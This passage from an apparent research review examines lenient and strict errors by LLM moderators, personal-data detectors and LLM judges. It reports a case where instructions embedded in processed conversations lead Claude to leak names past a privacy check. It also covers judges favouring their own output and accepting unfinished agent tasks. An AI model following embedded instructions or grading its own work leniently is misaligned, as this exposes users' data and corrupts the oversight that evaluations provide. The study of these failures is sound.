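In a second task, the prompt listed what was forbidden in a particular setting, such as the chat beside an esports match, and allowed everything else. Models often failed to adjust, especially when the rules permitted something that safety training discourages. Dong and colleagues give the example of a health forum that allows sexual topics. A moderator there should allow a question about pain during masturbation, but a model that follows its default behavior flags it. Such errors make moderation too strict, as one would expect if safety tuning taught models to react to certain subjects. The study cannot confirm that cause. It also excluded models that refused too often or could not keep to the answer format, so the most cautious assistants may be missing from the results.

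### Whose labels?

All the error rates so far assume that the benchmark's label is right. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, avoided this assumption by measuring whether systems agree with each other. They ran about 1.3 million constructed sentences through seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and the chat models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Whether a sentence counted as hate speech depended heavily on the system. When two systems disagree about a sentence, at least one must be wrong under any single policy. The study is better evidence of arbitrary moderation than of permissive bias, because the disagreement does not show whether the stricter or the more lenient system is wrong.

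People also disagree about the posts that divide models. The researchers who labelled the Bluesky posts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 on the labels themselves, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But when two of them reviewed posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had reached different decisions, and judged which decision was better, kappa fell to 0.27. They found it particularly hard to agree when one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, choosing the same decision in only 40% of those cases. A "miss" on such a post may just be a different reasonable reading of the rules.

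A single label can also combine several criteria. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) distinguishes explicit wording, harmful intent and actionable detail. A news report that quotes a slur contains explicit wording without harmful intent, while polite instructions for making a poison contain actionable detail without explicit wording. A model that classifies by intent will seem lenient on a benchmark whose annotators marked explicit wording, and strict on some items from a benchmark whose annotators did not.

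Hu checked the Safety-Flag labels by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items. Overall, both models agreed closely with the original labels (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87). But on Aegis, they agreed with each other (0.91) much more than with the benchmark (0.68 and 0.61). Either some Aegis labels are doubtful or the two models share a bias, and it is hard to tell which from only 25 items.

Reflection's report gives an idea of how much a difference in policy can matter. Ovalle and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash compare the labels in ten public benchmark sets with Reflection's policy, and they removed an item if both models thought its label conflicted with the policy. This eliminated 16% of the items, but the losses were very uneven:

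| | Labels of "harmful" removed | Labels of "safe" removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 31% | 3% |
| Responses | 33% | 3% |

If the two models were right, a classifier that applied Reflection's policy perfectly would appear to miss almost a third of the harmful items in the original benchmarks. On HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, Qwen3.8-27B missed 42% before the filtering and 3% afterward.

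The filtering could hide permissive bias. DeepSeek and GLM are chat models, and if both tend not to flag a certain kind of request, the procedure removes the items that would have shown this. Qwen3.8 was not used in the filtering, but it may have the same bias. Human reviewers who knew the policy could determine how many of the removed labels were wrong. Dong and colleagues' benchmark is circular in a similar way, since Claude Sonnet 4 helped label it and was then among the best performers.

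### No base models

None of these benchmarks tests a model before assistant tuning. Safety-Flag comes closest to a training comparison because it tests two models that share their pretraining, the ordinary assistant Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made the reasoning model by training a Llama model to imitate the written reasoning of a much larger one. The assistant had a c of −1.2 and a d′ of 0.4, while the reasoning model had a c of 0.1 and a d′ of 1.8. The large difference in c suggests that training after pretraining strongly affects a model's threshold.

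But Hu let only the reasoning model think before answering. The extra thinking could account for much of the change, for instance by weakening the tendency to choose (A) that had inflated Llama's false alarms. Making the reasoning model answer immediately, and swapping the answer letters for both models, would show how much of the difference comes from training.

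## Finding personal data: what chat models miss and why

A moderation model gives a whole text one label, but a detector of personally identifiable information (PII) usually has to mark the exact words that identify someone. A lenient detector therefore leaves some of those words unmarked instead of labeling the text "safe". Prompted chat models do miss personal data, but many also mark too much. Unclear definitions, scoring rules and unfamiliar names explain most reported misses at least as well as a reluctance to flag does.

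*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) calls the two errors leaks and over-redaction. A leak leaves a personal detail in the text, while over-redaction hides useful content. In the paper's example of a service that turns résumés into profiles, over-redaction could hide the skill "pallet jack" when the detector mistakes it for a person.

The criterion c is hard to calculate for this task. It requires a false-alarm rate, and a document has no fixed number of spans that are not personal data. Most studies report recall and precision instead, which together give the prediction bias:

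prediction bias = recall / precision − 1

This has the weakness described earlier, that misses and false alarms cancel out. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing each detector's false-alarm rate at 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and comparing recall. A chat model that returns only a list of names and numbers has no threshold to adjust this way.

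### Direct and indirect identifiers

Personal data can identify someone directly or indirectly, as two invented notes from a clinic show. The first reads "Ruth Amsell, account 40718826, called about her bill." The second reads "The vet in Little Marsh, who is 61, called about her bill." The name and account number in the first note are direct identifiers, because each points to one person. The job, town and age in the second are indirect identifiers, or quasi-identifiers, because each fits many people but together they probably fit only one.

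Older detectors mostly looked for fixed categories such as names, places and dates. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) argued that this approach misses descriptions of someone's appearance, profession or politics, and removes many dates and places that reveal nothing. Their benchmark contains 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in which annotators marked whatever a reader could use to identify a particular person.

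The test set in *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) contains 1,612 direct identifiers and 19,197 indirect ones. A detector that found all the direct identifiers but no indirect ones would have a recall of 8%, while one that did the reverse would have a recall of 92% despite missing every name. A single recall figure is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the omissions could do. *RAT-Bench* (2026) measures the harm more directly, by testing whether an attacker can still identify people from the anonymised text.

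### What counts as personal data

Whether an omission is an error depends on the definition of personal data. The résumé service deliberately keeps cities and states, which a benchmark might label as personal data. The test prompt in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) is limited to information about a real person "not in a public context". A model that leaves a mayor's name in a news report is following this instruction, but a benchmark that labels every name would count it as a miss.

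People disagree about such cases too. For *RedactionBench* (2026), Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues divided sensitive details into mandatory ones, which are unsafe to share anywhere, and contextual ones, which depend on the situation. The 85 people they asked to redact documents removed, on average, 89% of the mandatory items and 48% of the contextual ones. Some removed every contextual item and others hardly any, so leaving one in is not clearly too lenient.

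The benchmark's score does not count contextual items that a model leaves unredacted. Large general-purpose models with file-editing tools averaged 0.71, compared with 0.58 for the best dedicated detectors. On the documents from the user study, these models scored 0.81, and the participants' majority decisions scored 0.77. Because the score combines missed items and false redactions, a model that covers eight of ten mandatory items and makes two false redactions can score 8/12, the same as one that covers all ten and makes five false redactions (10/15).

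### Chat models against dedicated detectors

Several studies report misses and false alarms separately. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, compared GPT-4o with dedicated detectors, including OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which labels every token in a text. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) compared a prompted Gemma model with a system that combines a fine-tuned model and other tools. Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *PRvL*, gave GPT-4 examples of correct redactions retrieved from a labelled collection. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* tested dedicated systems on hospital records. The prediction biases below are calculated from the published figures, and GPT-4o's precision is calculated from its recall and F1.

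| Detector | Text | Recall | Precision | Prediction bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Prompted chat models** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | Synthetic medical text | 95% | 56% | +70% |
| Gemma 27B | Home addresses in crash reports | 89% | 61% | +46% |
| GPT-4 with examples | Synthetic English text | 90% | 89% | +2% |
| GPT-4 with examples | A different English dataset | 78% | 91% | −15% |
| **Dedicated or hybrid systems** | | | | |
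| Privacy Filter | Synthetic medical text | 82% | 32% | +152% |
| Privacy Filter | English financial text | 49% | 64% | −23% |
| Hybrid system | Home addresses in crash reports | 64% | 100% | −36% |
| Azure service | Hospital records | 95% | 93% | +2% |
| Fine-tuned AnonCAT | Hospital records | 85% | 98% | −13% |

GPT-4o and Gemma marked far too much, which is the opposite of permissive bias. The hybrid system marked the fewest spans relative to the correct number. Most street names in the crash reports are not home addresses, so Gemma's extra marks are understandable, but those marks would remove information that a road-safety researcher needs.

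GPT-4 became more lenient on the unfamiliar dataset, where it missed 22% of the personal data, probably because of the examples rather than its assistant training. Models that Garza and colleagues had trained specifically for redaction lost even more recall there, with one version of DeepSeek falling from 98% to 69%. All of these models had learned what to redact from one collection, and the new dataset may have contained kinds of text or identifiers that the collection lacked.

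The Privacy Filter's apparent bias depends heavily on the benchmark. It marked two and a half times as many spans as it should have on medical text and about a quarter too few on financial text. Uppala explains that it found formatted account numbers but missed employers' names and descriptions of benefits. OpenAI reports 98% recall and 97% precision for the filter on a benchmark whose labels OpenAI had corrected. By contrast, none of eight published systems reached an F1 of 0.14 on *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), which combines ten datasets with incompatible labels.

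Accuracy also varied by type of identifier. On average, the Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names. Emails and phone numbers have regular formats, while names vary between cultures and are often also ordinary words. Rule-based tools can both miss personal data and redact text that isn't personal data. According to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), a system using Microsoft's Presidio missed 159 names in tutoring transcripts, and over 90% of what it redacted as phone numbers was something else.

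*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. For the most sensitive category, which includes religion, health and criminal offences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77% of the items, GPT-4.1 74%, the Privacy Filter 57% and Presidio 7%. Both chat models had higher recall on this category than on less sensitive data. Lower recall would be more likely if safety tuning made them avoid delicate subjects. However, a word such as "Catholic" is easy to spot, and the synthetic text may state such facts more plainly than real records do.

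### Omissions that come from scoring

If the correct span is "John Smith" and the model marks "Mr John Smith", exact matching counts one miss and one false alarm, although the name is gone from the redacted text. Uppala used exact matching and suggests that this explains GPT-4o's low F1 on AI4Privacy, a synthetic dataset, where GPT-4o scored 0.54 and the Privacy Filter 0.86. But Uppala did not test this explanation, and in *REDACT* exact matching lowered the Privacy Filter's score much more than Claude's. The Privacy Filter's F1 fell from 0.51 when any overlap counted to 0.17 with exact matching, while Claude's fell only from 0.64 to 0.60. Each detector seems to have its own conventions for span boundaries, which suit some benchmarks better than others.

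Other scoring rules can also count adequate redactions as misses. *REDACT* labels a full name, the first name within it and the surname within it as three separate items. A model that lists only the full name hides all three but gets credit for one. The benchmark also labels placeholders such as "REDACTED" that have replaced names, though missing these harms no one. Some studies require the correct type as well as the correct span. *PII-Bench* (2025) found that models were better at locating personal data than at naming its type.

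Long documents could cause real omissions, because missing a single mention of a name reveals it. If a model catches each mention with 98% probability and the errors are independent, it catches all 20 mentions of a name 67% of the time. Vats and colleagues built a way to vary a record's length while keeping its personal data fixed, but they have not yet reported an experiment that does this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

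Sometimes the model does not return a usable answer. Garza and colleagues could not calculate recall for open models given neither redaction training nor examples, because the models often failed to produce the masked sentence. As in moderation, counting such failures as misses would make the models look more lenient than they are. Garza and colleagues also report large gains from "instruction tuning", but they mean training on redaction examples, not general training as an assistant. None of these studies compares a base model with its assistant-tuned version, so the claim that assistant training causes PII misses rests on analogy with other tasks.

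### Names that look like something else

Pham and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that chat models miss personal data. They collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, company, disease, mineral or bacterium. "Adomite", for example, is a surname that resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into two-sentence texts that could describe either a person or a thing, so long inputs and span boundaries can explain little of the result.

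The 12 models found between 59% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 87% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the unusual names. All but one found at least 96% of common American first names in similar texts. Flair, an older, conventional entity recogniser, found 83% of the unusual names, which was more than several chat models and slightly less than a few. In a later addendum, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92% to 93% without wrongly marking anything as a name.

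The errors suggest that the models misinterpreted the names. GPT-4o left out only 0.1% of company-like names, because when it did not label a name as a person, it nearly always labelled it as an organisation. It left out 84% of mineral-like names. The prompt offered a category for organisations but none for minerals, so a model that interpreted Adomite as a mineral had no category to list it under. The same mistake can therefore appear as a harmless wrong label or a serious omission, depending on the categories offered.

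The researchers also tried stricter prompts. One warned the model to consider carefully whether any unusual phrase could be a name or username. Another added a worked example in which "Italys" was a woman's name. They repeated the test on Reddit usernames that read like phrases, such as "too-old-for-this". The table gives recall:

| Model and prompt | All unusual names | Mineral-like names | Phrase-like usernames |
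| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini, original | 86% | 58% | 37% |
| with warning | 88% | 71% | 57% |
| with warning and example | 92% | 93% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 78% | 33% | 20% |
| with warning | 82% | 33% | 24% |
| with warning and example | 95% | 83% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20B, original | 84% | 38% | 19% |
| with warning | 84% | 43% | 34% |
| with warning and example | 87% | 67% | 36% |

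The warning alone raised GPT-5 mini's recall on usernames by 20 points, so the model could evidently recognise many of the usernames it had omitted. This is the best evidence of reluctance in the PII studies. The warning helped much less with unusual names overall. Most of the improvement there came from the worked example, which closely resembles the test items.

Under every prompt, fewer than 0.6% of the names the models marked were false positives, but the test gave them little opportunity to make this error, since each text contained only one name and it always belonged to a person. Running the same prompts on texts about real minerals and companies would show whether the models had become better at recognising people or just more willing to call any name a person. Human volunteers classified 66% of the unusual names as people, but they also classified 40% of the names of real places,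 companies and other things as people.

### Instructions hidden in the data

A chat model can also leak a name because it follows an instruction in the text it is processing. Pham and colleagues tested the prompts from Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude without exposing individual users. Clio asks Claude to summarise conversations and leave all proper nouns out of the summaries. They wrote conversations in which a user asked for a paraphrase, and in half of them the user also asked the assistant to keep a particular name intact.

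That request was meant for the original assistant, but it raised the share of summaries containing an unusual name from 3.9% to 18.2%. For common names, the share stayed at 7.6%. Claude seems to have followed the request mainly when it was unsure that the word was a name. Assistant training teaches models to follow instructions, so this error is plausibly linked to that training, but it is not a general reluctance to flag personal data.

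Clio's second check would not reliably catch these leaks. It asks Claude to rate the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5 and discards those below 3. Summaries that leaked a common name after the misplaced request averaged 1.4, but those that leaked a mineral-like name averaged 3.4, above the cutoff. A checker that also mistakes the name for a mineral does not treat it as personal data.

However, a model can be strict when it checks another tool's redactions. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used an LLM to look for leaks left by bc2, a tool that removes racial information from case narratives before prosecutors decide on charges. Many of the leaks the LLM reported were borderline, which the researchers attribute to its "skeptical disposition". Because the LLM and bc2 might still miss the same racial information, the researchers also had people label a small random sample and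 used those labels to correct the estimated leak rates.

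## Judges of correctness and quality that approve too much

LLM judges sometimes check another tool's redactions, but more often they mark answers right or wrong or decide whether work is good enough. In these tasks, a miss means accepting a wrong answer or bad work, and a false alarm means rejecting a correct answer or good work.

Studies of judges usually treat acceptance as the positive outcome. They report a true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and a true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong answers it rejects. The TNR is therefore the hit rate used in earlier sections, and one minus the TPR is the false-alarm rate.

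Many judges are much more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one, partly because they can't tell the two apart. Several recent judges are too strict instead.

### Marking quiz answers

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used a task with little room for disagreement. Eleven assistant-tuned language models and two simple string-matching programs judged nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Each language-model judge saw the question, a list of accepted answers and the response, and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". Individual human markers agreed with the human majority 98.5% of the time.

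To measure leniency, the researchers assumed that a judge applies the marking criteria properly with probability Pc. The rest of the time it ignores the answer and says "correct" with probability P+. This gives

TPR = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+

TNR = Pc + (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+)

Adding the two equations removes P+ and leaves TPR + TNR = 1 + Pc, so

Pc = TPR + TNR − 1

In this model, a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it ignores the criteria and happens to say "correct". Therefore 1 − TNR = (1 − Pc) × P+, and

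P+ = (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR)

The paper's equations lead to the same formulas, but its explanation contains two slips. It calls two quantities "rates" when they are shares of all answers, and it gives the chance of rejecting a wrong answer by luck as 1 − Pc, although its equation for the TNR correctly uses 1 − P+.

Ten of the eleven language models had a P+ well above 0.5, which Thakur and colleagues interpret as a tendency to say "correct" when in doubt. The exception was JudgeLM 7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, with a P+ of 0.19. But its apparent harshness conflicts with the scores in the same paper. JudgeLM marked about 75% of answers correct, compared with 70% for people, whereas its published Pc and P+ imply only about 53%. Four other small judges show discrepancies of 5 to 13 points. The estimates for the remaining six match their average scores to within about a point, and the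 table converts them into error rates, d′ and c:

| Judge | Pc | P+ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% | 2% | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% | 4% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 23% | 3% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
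| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.3% | 3.1 | 1.1 |

All six judges were lenient, but Pc and d′ lead to different conclusions about Llama 2 70B. Its Pc is the lowest in the table, which suggests that it often failed to apply the criteria. Its d′ is the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, which suggests that it could separate right from wrong answers equally well but had a much higher threshold for rejecting them. Pc falls whenever a judge's threshold moves far from neutral, even if its ability stays the same, so a low Pc is not good evidence that a judge lacks ability.

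The judges' mistakes were concentrated on answers that were partly right. The researchers sorted the errors in 900 answers from a small Llama model and checked how often the best judges caught each kind. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as "December" where the full answer was "December 20". Llama 3 70B rejected 97% and 23%, respectively.

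The human markers had an explicit rule to mark vague answers wrong, but the judges' main prompt did not include it. Some of the judges' leniency may therefore come from a reasonable reading of incomplete instructions. Adding written guidelines slightly improved the best judges' agreement with people but reduced it for weaker judges.

Some judges, notably Llama 2 70B, also marked many answers as correct when every answer was simply "Yes" or "Sure". The researchers suggest that a judge given an irrelevant answer may instead evaluate one of the reference answers in the prompt. Such errors would come from misunderstanding the task, though they appear as leniency in the results.

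### Reviewing feedback on faulty programs

Judges do much worse without a list of accepted answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote comments to help the students fix their mistakes. The same models then labelled every comment, including their own, "valid" or "invalid".

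Human experts labelled every comment from six of the writers. They counted a comment as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that was not in the program. Unnecessary but accurate explanations counted as valid. Between 86.5% and 95.4% of each writer's comments were valid, and about 7.5% of the roughly 6,000 labelled comments were invalid.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Accuracy is a poor measure of this failure because so few comments were invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would still be right about 91% of the time.

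Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, 83.8%. Both analyses can be applied to it and to a judge at the 96% and 25% marks:

| | TPR | TNR | Pc | P+ | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge at the 96% and 25% marks | 96% | 25% | 0.21 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The typical judge was therefore poor at telling valid comments from invalid ones and biased toward accepting both. Its d′ of 1.1 is far below the 2.6 to 3.4 of the judges with reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than twice as many invalid comments, but apparently only because it rejected both kinds more readily.

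Removing the judge's reluctance to reject comments would help less than the low TNR suggests. Among 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, the typical judge would catch 19 invalid comments and wrongly reject 37 valid ones. At the neutral threshold, it would catch 53 but wrongly reject about 270. A teacher who wants to protect students from bad advice might accept that, but someone who wants to discard few valid comments would not. Separating valid from invalid comments more accurately would require a more capable judge or more information, such as the result of running each suggested fix.

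Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness bias", but they define it as a high TPR with a low TNR, which describes the errors without explaining them. "Valid" was both the favourable verdict and the agreeable answer, as "correct" was for the trivia judges. Acquiescence, sycophancy and a habit of producing certain words could all lower the TNR. Neither study asked "Does this comment contain a mistake?", which would help to separate a habit of saying "yes" from a habit of approving.

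The prompt may also have encouraged approval. It warned that the comments might be invalid, but it described them as a teaching assistant's work, and the only verdict shown in its worked example was "valid". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) shows how much examples can matter, using a judge of answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples in the prompt were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers in one dataset and 83% in another, 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. With balanced examples, or examples skewed equally far toward rejection, it stayed within 2.5 points of the consensus.

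If the judge had merely copied the balance of its examples, it should have become too strict when most of them were rejections, but it did not. It seems to have been easier to make the judge lenient than harsh. A single example in a different task may have a smaller effect, so we cannot tell from this result how much of the leniency toward programming comments came from the prompt.

Neither study shows whether assistant training caused the leniency, because every language model used as a judge had already been trained as an assistant. Thakur and colleagues tested base models, but only on answering questions, not on judging answers. Sato and colleagues' finding that quality scores cluster near 8 after tuning is closer to the needed comparison of judges with and without that training, but it does not establish leniency.

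### How lenient judging inflates scores

Developers often use a judge's approval rate to estimate how good a model is. If g is the true share of a writer's output that is valid, then

observed approval = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

If 60% of a writer's output is valid, the judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would approve 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.876, or about 88% of it. The first term is the valid work the judge accepts, and the second is the invalid work it accepts.

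The table shows what other writers would score, assuming that the judge's two rates stay the same:

| Truly valid output | Approval from the typical judge | Approval from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% | 82% |
| 80% | 92% | 76% |
| 60% | 88% | 69% |
| 30% | 81% | 58% |

The typical judge would show a gap of only 14 points between the best and worst writers, although the real gap is 65. Substituting Pc and P+ into the equation explains why:

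observed approval − g = (1 − Pc) × (P+ − g)

A judge overrates writers whose true quality is below P+ and underrates those above it. Pc is the fraction of a real difference in quality between writers that appears in their scores. For the typical judge, Pc is 0.21, so a ten-point improvement in quality would raise approval by only about two points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with different notation. In its example, the judge overrates systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above 75%. An average score can therefore look unbiased even though the judge accepts many wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo gave the quiz-takers an average of 69%, close to the human average of 70%, because its P+ of 0.69 nearly matched the share of correct answers. That average alone would not show that its threshold was mildly lenient.

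The quiz results also show the predicted compression. Llama 2 70B scored the weakest model at 67.5%, 11.5 points above the human score of 56%, and the strongest at 96.75%, about 5 points above the human score of 91.5%.

A lenient judge would rank models correctly, given enough data, if it were better than chance and its error rates were the same for every model. It may therefore be adequate for choosing between two models, though its errors shrink the measured difference between them, so the comparison needs more data. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a model is good enough to release.

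With human labels for a sample of correct and incorrect answers, a developer can estimate the judge's TPR and TNR and work backwards:

g = (observed approval − 1 + TNR) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the typical judge, the denominator is only 0.21, so a one-point error in the approval rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the estimate of g. Errors in the estimated TPR and TNR add further uncertainty. The correction can remove the bias, but it can't make up for how little information a poor judge provides.

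### Voting, vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues tried several ways of estimating the true quality of the six labelled writers. The individual judges mostly overrated the writers, but the largest error by any one judge was an underestimate of 17.6 points. That judge approved 75.2% of a writer's comments, while people approved 92.8%.

A majority vote counted a comment as valid if at least eight of the fourteen judges accepted it. The largest error was still 14.8 points, partly because this rule counted missing or badly formatted verdicts, 9.7% of the total, as votes against the comment. Repairing the formatting cut the missing verdicts to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points. The majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

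Voting works best when judges make independent mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between votes when juries of similar models chose between two responses, and found 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 juries and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries. By the usual formula for averaging correlated votes, fourteen votes with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.05 independent votes. The votes in Jain and colleagues' mixed panel were probably less correlated, but all fourteen judges still missed the same 26% of the invalid comments, so no way of counting their votes could have caught those comments.

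A veto makes it easier to reject a comment. When four "invalid" votes were enough to reject one, the largest error fell to 2.8 points. The panel accepted 95.5% of valid comments and rejected 30.9% of invalid ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 1.1, so it was still a poor and lenient detector of individual mistakes. Its estimates were accurate mainly because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Out of 925 valid and 75 invalid comments, it would reject about 42 valid ones and accept about 52 invalid ones, so it would approve 93.5% of comments when 92.5% were valid.

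This cancellation depends on the writer being good. If the panel's rates stayed the same, a writer with 60% valid comments would still score about 85%. The researchers also used human labels to choose the threshold of four, and at least 86.5% of each of the six labelled writers' comments were valid, so the result does not show that the veto works for weak writers.

The regression method applies the approval equation to all 196 pairings of the fourteen writers and fourteen judges, each of which has an observed approval rate. From these rates, it estimates 42 unknowns: a g for each writer, and a TPR and a TNR for each judge. It chooses values that predict the observed rates well while staying close to the human-labelled data, with the heaviest penalty for errors in a judge's TNR.

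The human labels are needed because a high approval rate could come from good writers or lenient judges. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one writer were enough to match the best voting method, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points.

That last figure, 1.2, is not directly comparable with the veto's 2.8 points. Calibrating on five labelled writers leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is the average error over the six possible test writers, while 2.8 is the largest error among all six. The regression still looks better, because its worst result with at least four labelled writers beat the best voting method. But it estimates the overall quality of a writer's output and doesn't identify which comments are wrong. It also assumes that a judge treats every writer alike.

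### Newer judges, lenient and strict

Recent evidence suggests that judges still often approve unfinished or incorrect work. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Accepting an incomplete task was every judge's most common error and accounted for two-thirds of all errors. Developers can use these verdicts as training rewards, so a judge that accepts unfinished tasks could train an agent to stop early.

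Counts like these depend partly on how many tasks failed, but *OSReward* also measured separately how often each judge recognised successes and failures. Most judges recognised successes more reliably than failures, and the difference grew on harder tasks. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, accepted fewer genuine successes and caught more failures.

*SLMJury* (2026) found a weaker tendency to approve too much in small models that marked answers to mathematics and reasoning questions. In about 60% to 65% of their errors, its three best judges, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models, accepted a wrong answer. That split alone does not establish a bias, because a judge that erred equally often on right and wrong answers would also produce it if 60% to 65% of the answers were wrong. The judges sometimes rejected correct mathematics because the solution used unusual notation or an unfamiliar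 derivation, which suggests that they failed to understand the work.

The clearest evidence of strict judges comes from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which compared 60 combinations of models, prompts and rating scales. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. When Gemini 3.7 Flash made an error on items labelled "near-agreement", it always wrongly accepted the response, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b always wrongly rejected it.

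Longer and more detailed prompts made the judges stricter. With the basic prompt, 81% of the judges' errors were wrongly accepted answers, compared with 52% for a long prompt. With a short prompt, a judge may accept a partly correct answer because it has no explanation of what is missing, as when the trivia judges accepted vague dates. Accuracy was high with every prompt design, so these percentages describe few mistakes, and a judge whose errors were mostly rejections may still have rejected little good work.

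All these recent models are assistants too, yet GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra make only strict errors on the near-agreement items. It is therefore more plausible that some ways of training assistants make some judges lenient than that assistant training always does.

### Judging their own work

A judge may be more lenient toward its own output than toward other models' output. Researchers call this self-preference, and it is distinct from permissive bias. A judge that accepts 40% of wrong answers from every model, including itself, is lenient without favouring itself. If it accepts 10% of its own wrong answers and 2% of other models', it favours itself but is quite strict overall.

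Early measurements had trouble separating self-preference from quality. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, models scored news summaries written by themselves and others. If GPT-4 gave Claude 2's summary a 2 and its own a 3, Claude 2's normalised score was 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. That score could mean that GPT-4 favoured itself or that it had written the better summary.

One solution is to use requirements that a program can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge whether responses met requirements such as "no commas", or whether code would pass particular tests. They looked only at requirements that a response had really failed, and calculated

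self-preference ratio = (share of the judge's own failures that it passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instruction-following, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most were too close to 1 to be statistically significant. On programming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, gpt-oss-120b about 6 and GPT-5 about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its large ratio probably reflects a very low error rate on other models' code as well as leniency toward its own.

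For medical advice, where the requirements are less objective, Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points relative to this panel, and self-preference shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. But both Llama 4 models had ratios clearly below 1, meaning they passed fewer of their own failures than of other models' failures.

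*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more consistent effect when eight models ranked answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Even two Qwen models whose answers usually ranked near the bottom favoured their own. But a ranking cannot measure general leniency, because some answer always has to come last.

Even a comparison limited to wrong answers can mislead, because a judge that got a question wrong may not know the right answer and might choose its own by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong or inferior answer with another model's, while keeping the question and the better answer the same. If the judge chose the other model's inferior answer just as often, self-preference could not be the reason.

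Across sixteen models and nine datasets, about half of the previously reported effects lost statistical significance. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty in the judge, but the abstract uses the same figure for a different quantity, so the individual results are a better guide. The table shows these results for Qwen 2.5 models on general requests. A panel of three other models decided which answer was worse.

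| Judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over choosing another model's worse answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
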